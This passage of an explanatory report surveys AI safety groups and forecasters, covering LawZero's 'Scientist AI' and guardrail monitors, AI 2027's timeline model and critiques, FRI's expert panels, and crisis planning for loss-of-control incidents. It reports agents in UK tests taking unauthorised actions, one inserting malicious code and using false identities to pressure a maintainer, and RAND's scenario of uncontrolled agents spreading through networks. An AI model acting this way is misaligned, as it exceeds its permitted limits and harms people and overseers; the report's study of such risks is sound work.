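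Commercial money lets Goodfire work at a scale few charities could afford. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The same month, Goodfire's engineers described how to collect activations from a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers set during training.

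The money also ties Goodfire to the companies whose models it studies. Like Apollo, it is now placing researchers inside OpenAI, but Goodfire's are there mainly to help OpenAI's staff find and correct problems during training. It will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation, and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal is a good sign of independence, but Goodfire's investors will eventually want a return. Given these ties, its work at OpenAI does not count as an outside inspection.

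### LawZero: an AI without goals

LawZero agrees with much of MIRI's diagnosis but thinks the problem has a technical solution. Yoshua Bengio, who advises governments through his reviews of AI risk, launched the nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025 with over a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put its funding at $30 million, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article, put it at $40 million. These are probably the same sum in US and Canadian dollars.

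Today's models learn first by imitating human writing and then by earning approval for their answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both stages can produce unintended goals. People write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates their writing well may pick up some of those goals, and a model trained to seek approval may learn to flatter or deceive. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict what happens without preferring any outcome.

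It would treat human writing as evidence to explain, not as an example to follow. If an executive writes that a product is safe, the system should learn that the executive wrote this. The product may be safe, or the executive may want to sell it. The system would weigh many such explanations, or theories, and average their predictions:

*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

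A theory counts for more if it was plausible to begin with and explains the data well. The system's training would reward it only for how well its theories explain the data, never for what happens after someone reads its answer. It would therefore have no incentive to give an answer that changes the world in its favour. Separate code that people could inspect would handle any web searches or tool use they wanted, and a guardrail would block any output that seemed too risky.

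In July 2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training would be extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system of this kind. According to LawZero, serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes towards it. The argument depends heavily on that last point. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a disaster needs ten false answers, each with a 1% chance. The chance of all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, if the errors are independent, but 1% if a single hidden cause would make all ten false together. The proof is about a training method under ideal conditions, and LawZero still has to show that a large neural network comes close enough to them.

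Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he is now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals, but that doesn't guarantee anyone will build it in time. Companies sell agents because customers want work done, and a system that only predicts would have to compete with those agents. Bengio says such a system could check agents instead of replacing them, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would do harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

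But he accepts that such a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, which makes money the main obstacle. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, roughly 30,000 times LawZero's initial funding. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version. The plan is sensible for a small group, but it leaves the decision about funding that version to the companies now racing to build better agents, or to governments that have so far spent far less.

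### Where universities fit in

Many people in this field move between universities and independent groups. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, and Goodfire's researchers have given guest lectures at Stanford. Bengio's contributors to the 2026 International AI Safety Report included researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, as well as Charlotte Stix of Apollo, who led the work on loss of control.

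University researchers are particularly useful for checking other people's methods, as the two Berkeley statisticians did with METR's chart. *EvalDetectBench*, another example, has contributors from the University of Pennsylvania, the London training programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. Other researchers can repeat its tests on any model they can reach over the internet. Li and colleagues found that earlier measurements of test awareness were flawed because they mixed conversations written by different models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change which models seemed most aware.

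Academics can do this kind of work without a company's permission, but they couldn't have done Apollo's study of o3, which needed unfinished versions of the model that only OpenAI had.

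## Forecasting groups and their record

Forecasters, like the Berkeley statisticians who checked METR's chart, can do most of their work without a company's permission. Epoch AI measures trends and extrapolates them. The AI Futures Project writes scenarios with specific dates and supports them with a computer model. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects probabilities from experts and superforecasters. All three methods now have a record, and their most common error has been to underestimate AI.

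### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, collects data on the computing power, cost and test scores of AI models. One difficulty is that tests wear out. A model that scores 95% has almost no room left to improve, and nobody can compare its score directly with a result on a newer, harder test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR used at Anthropic, puts many tests on one scale. For a model of capability *C* and a test of difficulty *D*, it assumes a score of

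*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that test rise as models improve. Epoch looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores it has. Models don't need to take the same tests. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, the medium test shows how far apart the models are, which in turn fixes the distance between the easy and hard tests.

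Epoch arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best models improved by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that the trend in METR's chart sped up by a similar factor at about the same time. The match is useful because the index covers subjects other than coding, though companies train their models hard for many of the tests behind both measures.

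It is hard to judge what 15 points mean in practice, but revenue gives a partial indication. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue also depends on other things, such as how much of its computing power a company devotes to customers.

Extending a trend gives good forecasts until the trend changes, and forecasters have trouble predicting when that will happen. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power. The reasoning was good, but METR's November 2026 update still showed the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. The slowdown could yet come in 2027.

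### How the AI 2027 model works

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He joined OpenAI's policy team a year later and left in 2024 to found the AI Futures Project. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the 2021 forecast could almost pass for a history of the four years after it. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge.

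AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, told the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication they were earlier than the team's medians, so the scenario was never quite a prediction that these events would happen in 2027.

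Behind it is an estimate of when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the team's two methods has five steps:

1. Start with the length of task that the best model completes 80% of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Choose the length at which a model would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and another forecaster chose six weeks.
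3. Extend METR's trend until it reaches that length.
4. Add a few months for the model to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait, because AI will already be speeding up research along the way.

The second method starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks. It estimates when models will reach the top scores, then adds time for each way real work is harder than the benchmark.

A separate forecast covers what happens next. Automated coders let the company test ideas faster, which helps it build a system that is also better than people at choosing which experiments to run. That system does the research for its successors. In the scenario, going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

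### The disputed curve

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal took the model's code apart. The main complaint was about the third step. The team had put almost half its weight on a curve where each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*t* = *T* (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This total can never exceed 10*T*, however many doublings there are. The team's central value for *T* was 4.5 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

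Going from 15-minute tasks to Lifland's ten years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, takes 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that would take about 73 months. On the shrinking schedule, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it would take 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) ≈ 37 months. The choice of curve therefore moves the date by three years. The starting point hardly matters on the shrinking schedule, since the result would come just five months later if the models of 2025 had been able to do only one-second tasks. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today needs strong evidence for its curve, and titotal found very little.

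The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) concedes several mistakes. The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug that titotal found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

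But the team defended the curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. The team also argued that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do, so a model that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs few new skills for a 2,000-year one.

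The first argument shows that the curve must steepen at some point if AI is to surpass people at everything. But it doesn't show when the curve will steepen or that 10% per doubling is the right amount, and a dated forecast needs both. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project itself described this uncertainty as a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons.

### A different measure of progress

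In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone was now an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

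In August 2026 the team added a method that does not use time horizons. They estimate how many times faster AI makes engineers at leading companies, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up for an automated coder at 20. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 as the date for an automated coder.

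This is easier to follow than the old curve, but nobody has measured the current speed-up well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible value. Starting from 1.04 would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average Anthropic's staff gave in an April survey, would bring it forward to September 2027.

### How AI 2027 has scored

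The AI 2027 scenario makes many dated numerical predictions, so its team could grade them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to 75% after getting more data. In August 2026 the team also graded later predictions and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures used.

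| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| AI agents that impress in demonstrations but are unreliable and little used as personal assistants (2025) | Largely right |
| Coding automation becomes the main story of early 2026 | Right, according to the team |
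| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months behind on Epoch's index |

The grade for coding time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so the second figure is the fairer test of what the team told them.

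The authors graded their own work and chose how to combine the measures, but they published a spreadsheet of the individual predictions and reported some embarrassing grades. The worst was for public attention to AI, where the survey they had picked showed no progress. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the scenario began, which put actual progress well behind the scenario on that measure.

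After 16 months, AI 2027 has got more right than most scenarios of its kind. The main events so far have come in roughly the order it described, a little late. But its most important part, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, is still in the future, and accurate forecasts of revenue and benchmarks are only weak evidence about that jump.

### The estimates of November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

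The team now forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace all the people doing research at an AI company. The second is a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which would beat the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work. If nobody deliberately slows development, every author expects the superhuman researcher in 2027. They give the top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030.

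They used several methods:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running the full model many times and keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

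The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The last method also assumes that the model is right and only its settings were wrong. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong, in which case its most extreme runs are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

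In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but questions how much of the speedup is due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

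Tadepalli also finds the staff's estimates hard to believe. A sevenfold speed-up in each researcher's work, enough to explain most of the acceleration, would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed over having no AI.

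Tadepalli's best point is about the second milestone, a system that beats every expert. METR studied the automation of AI research, which has a lot of data and quick feedback. The experience that surgeons, lawyers and managers learn from may be slow for AI companies to collect, and METR's findings at Anthropic don't address that. The 2027 date for a superhuman researcher is therefore much better supported than the odds of reaching the second milestone.

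Others shifted their views less. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the normal expectation. But he also thinks giving it a negligible chance is clearly a mistake.

The AI Futures Project also campaigns on its conclusions, calling for AI companies to pause research as soon as possible and for an international agreement to follow. It also uses its model to judge policies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Events in the autumn differed so much from the model's forecasts that it can't support that much precision, though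 it may still rank the policies correctly.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI leaves the modelling to the forecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Most superforecasters earn the title by doing very well in geopolitical forecasting contests, so they are good at forecasting in general but often know little about AI.

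Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with others from their own group, and then joined mixed teams where superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. FRI paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The two groups mostly failed to persuade each other, and at the end the median AI expert still gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

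Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked about results due by 2025. FRI scored those forecasts in September 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
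| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, so the Brier score for that forecast is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for the experts. Over the four rows, the superforecasters average about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

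The same burst of progress produced all four bad misses, so they are closer to one miss than to four independent ones. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's near-term questions, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and expect change to be slow. This works well for wars and elections but badly for a technology that improves several-fold a year.

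### The expert panel

Since June 2025 FRI has run a three-year panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters, with surveys of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three rounds.

FRI misreported an early result. It had asked what share of the panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events, but it reported the answers as the probability of each. Someone who is 60% sure of moderate progress might expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens, so the two numbers can differ a lot. FRI corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

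Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under FRI's definition, a commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform". The comparison covers every sector and uses people's performance in 2025. The cost of running the model, called inference cost, must also be "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

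Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median years were 2050 and 2047 respectively. Both dates are about two decades after 2029, the year Ray Kurzweil has long predicted for human-level AI, although he defines it differently.

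News reports usually leave out that these dates assume AGI will arrive this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance comes by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, which makes 20% overall. Lifland and colleagues gave 35% to 65% for a similar, arguably stronger system twelve years sooner. Their forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down and sets no limit on its cost, which explains part of the gap. Timing also matters, because FRI's panel answered six months before METR's study of Anthropic. Even so, people who follow AI professionally disagree widely about when such systems will arrive.

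The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check. In April, the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This showed that the public's forecast was too low, and it was only about 20 minutes short of the other two forecasts with almost eight months of the year left.

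In the same survey, experts expected the eight-hour mark to be reached in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes 1.37 doublings, or less than ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. At that pace, the mark would be reached in early 2027.

Experts and superforecasters have both revised their forecasts in the direction of the evidence. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 almost twice as much as experts did. The superforecasters had started lower, and the two groups now nearly agree.

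FRI is also studying whether AI can do this forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI models much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Policy planners need answers to conditional questions most, and FRI is preparing a new test of how well AI answers them.

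### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours. She gave a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours, and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

She worked it out in her head. As a rule of thumb, horizons had doubled about twice a year, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 hours, and she added a little because growth seemed to be speeding up. Cotra later did the sum properly for three different periods:

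| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 3.9 months | 5 × 2^(12/3.9) ≈ 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 5 × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 54 hours |

All three use the same data and method. The results differ more than threefold because a small difference in the doubling time compounds over a year. Both faster trends end above 40 hours, so her upper range was too low even without new evidence. She also counted from the start of January, although the record dated from late November, which left out a month of growth.

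Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra's median forecast was for growth from 5 hours to 24, or two and a quarter doublings, and reaching 12 hours took one and a quarter of them. By early March she wrote that 24 hours was no longer very plausible. Over the remaining ten months, the horizon would grow to about 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it had before, and to 87 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

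The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, but Cotra didn't rely on it alone. The test had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

Her January forecasts also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that a company could fire its entire technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. With less than four weeks left, that hasn't happened. She thought it unlikely, so its absence so far is little evidence of good or bad judgement.

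### Why forecasters miss in both directions

Cotra made a typical mistake by giving too much weight to a long average when the recent rate was faster. She concluded that she should have looked at the past year instead of the past seven. FRI's panel seems to have made a similar mistake in April. *METR Time Horizons* clearly identified the faster rate but still predicted that it would fade.

Even forecasters who expected fast progress have underestimated it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecast that models' time horizons would be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, but the real figure seems to be about 20 times. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. One sceptic attacked the practice of extending METR's trend in *Reactions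 to METR task length paper are insane*, then added a note in 2026 that read "It looks like I was wrong!"

Forecasters who use only last year's rate can mistake a temporary burst for a new trend. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. It is right to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but people who planned around each new date would have had to change their plans twice in about a year.

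Most of the forecasts that were too high were not about open-ended growth. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual top score was 81%. AI 2027 also overestimated progress on this test. Progress on a test has to slow down eventually because scores can't exceed 100%, and the last problems are often the hardest or have faulty answers. The same survey respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue, which has no such ceiling, by about half.

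AI 2027 also overestimated what institutions would do by mid-2026. In its chapter on that period, the Chinese government has taken charge of the country's AI projects, and the leading American company can protect itself from criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The AI Futures Project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level of security, partly because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

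## Groups that plan for crises and social change

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will outperform people at most work, and governments can't wait for agreement before deciding how to prepare. Crisis planners ask who would respond if an AI system caused an emergency, and what powers and tools they would need. Other groups plan for longer-lasting upheavals in science, work and politics, and disagree about how fast the changes will come.

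### Planning without probabilities

Governments usually prepare for crises by ranking dangers by likelihood and harm, then preparing most for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, so they were of little use against Covid-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue that ranking suits AI even less well, because experts disagree too much about AI's future and Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away.

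Their alternative, which they borrowed from defence planning, is to ask what a government should be able to do across many possible futures. It has four steps:

1. Write the scenarios. The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, a small group using AI to take power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each kind has three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three features give 2³ = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each.
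2. List the capabilities. Each is an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. There are 65.
3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Raters judge whether it is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and how much damage using it would do.
4. Choose a rule and count the scenarios in which each capability passes.

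The fixed features are meant to stop planners from writing the same scenario many times. An earlier American list of 15 national emergencies included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the preparations that followed. The rules in the fourth step correspond to different attitudes to risk:

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps, without severe side effects |
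| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps, and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | helps, has no replacement, and the scenario threatens human existence |

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and did the rating itself. Under most rules, getting government institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, which getting institutions to act passed in about one of 28 scenarios, while shutting off AI systems already in use passed in about nine.

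If the wider ranking is sound, a government could start work before deciding how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap measures: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking its working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Chatham House, a London think tank, similarly wants international bodies to adapt their existing procedures. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks caused by AI.

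The method still relies partly on implicit probabilities, because counting every scenario once gives each the same weight. The result therefore depends on which scenarios are in the library. A capability that helped in eight cyberattack scenarios and nowhere else would score 8/28, or 29%. If the team added eight more cyberattack scenarios where it helped, the score would rise to 16/36, or 44%, even though the world hadn't changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and argue that it is at least visible.

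A harder problem is that capabilities depend on each other. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any of those 12 were missing. A government that bought only the three top-ranked capabilities might gain nothing in those scenarios. A ranking of single capabilities doesn't account for these dependencies, so planners would also have to compare packages of capabilities.

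### Britain's missing powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on AI security incidents in September 2025. According to Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it found that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and relied on fragile voluntary promises from companies. The centre wanted a law that would require AI companies to report serious incidents and, in an emergency, let ministers demand information, give companies orders and restrict access to a model.

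Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that officials relying on laws written decades ago might be pulling levers "not really attached to anything". He accepts that dangerous models will be more widely available than the centre would like, and his 34 proposals focus on the consequences. That focus made them easier to reconcile with the government's hopes for economic growth than rules on the models themselves would have been.

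A year later, ministers had adopted little of this. In September 2026 they rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, which argues that such a switch would work only with international agreement. In October they asked the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department to work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. Even the requirement to report incidents might apply only to the victims.

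Within days, the government proposed a much stronger clause for its cyber security bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The proposal partly answers Polo, but on 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a model's use.

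### Who would notice, and who would be in charge

RAND, an American research nonprofit, studied the same problem for incidents in which an AI system escapes human control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. Nobody had set a threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary security tools might also fail if a system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed. RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control, compulsory reporting, tracking of computing power and regular drills.

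RAND also runs its own drills. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through networks worldwide. RAND ran the exercise four times with different people. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, so identifying the culprit became the most urgent need. They also wanted backup communications and a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down, and said the United States had no such plan.

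In RAND's scenario, the agents were almost everywhere before anyone identified them, so it isn't surprising that participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need than of how such a crisis would unfold. The RAND centre that ran it receives gifts from Jaan Tallinn, Longview and Coefficient Giving (under its old name), who fund much of the AI safety field. RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

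The United States has since filled a few of the gaps. In October 2026, three federal agencies published a voluntary definition of a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone telling it to. California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on emergency preparedness, says no federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had already recommended contingency plans for such cases.

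A shared definition would also help countries compare near misses. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* makes this case, citing the British institute's tests of July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who was outside the test and had no emergency plan to follow, stopped the agent by refusing.

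### A century of progress in a decade

Crisis plans mostly deal with a single emergency. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, ask what would happen if many large changes came almost at once. They argue AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

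Their argument starts from an estimate that AI's total research effort was growing roughly 25-fold a year, because of more computing power and more efficient models, while human research effort grew by about 4% a year. If AI's contribution matched that of all human researchers combined, one more year at those rates would make total research effort about 13 times as large.

Thirteen times the effort would speed up progress by less than 13 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries come first. As a rough illustration, suppose speed rises only with the square root of effort. Going ten times as fast would then take 100 times the effort, which 25-fold annual growth would supply in ln 100 / ln 25 ≈ 1.4 years. The argument's weak point is that this kind of effort may not be able to replace laboratories, clinical trials and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse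 expect physical experiments to slow some fields, but think better designs, simulations and robots would make up for much of the delay.

They reject the idea that solving alignment would solve everything else. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners could help them seize a country. Other problems on their list include:

- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones
- rulers who no longer need soldiers or officials to cooperate with them
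- the moral and legal status of AI systems that might have experiences
- a race for resources in space
- persuasion and false information that make it harder for societies to reason

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can leave many of these problems to the future, when they will have better AI advisers, but must start preparing now for those that will arrive before the advisers do or whose solutions depend on slow human institutions. They give priority to preventing extreme concentrations of power, because a group that had taken control could ignore good advice. They also want early work on the legal status of AI systems, rules for space, and AI tools that help people make decisions. Agreements to share power or resources may be easier to reach now, while no country or company knows who will come out ahead.

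This is a good reason to start on slow tasks, but it doesn't show that today's researchers can do them well. Rules written now for space or digital minds might suit the eventual technology no better than Britain's influenza plan suited Covid-19. The case for limits on power is stronger, because they would be useful even if progress stayed at its present speed.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own delays. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it.

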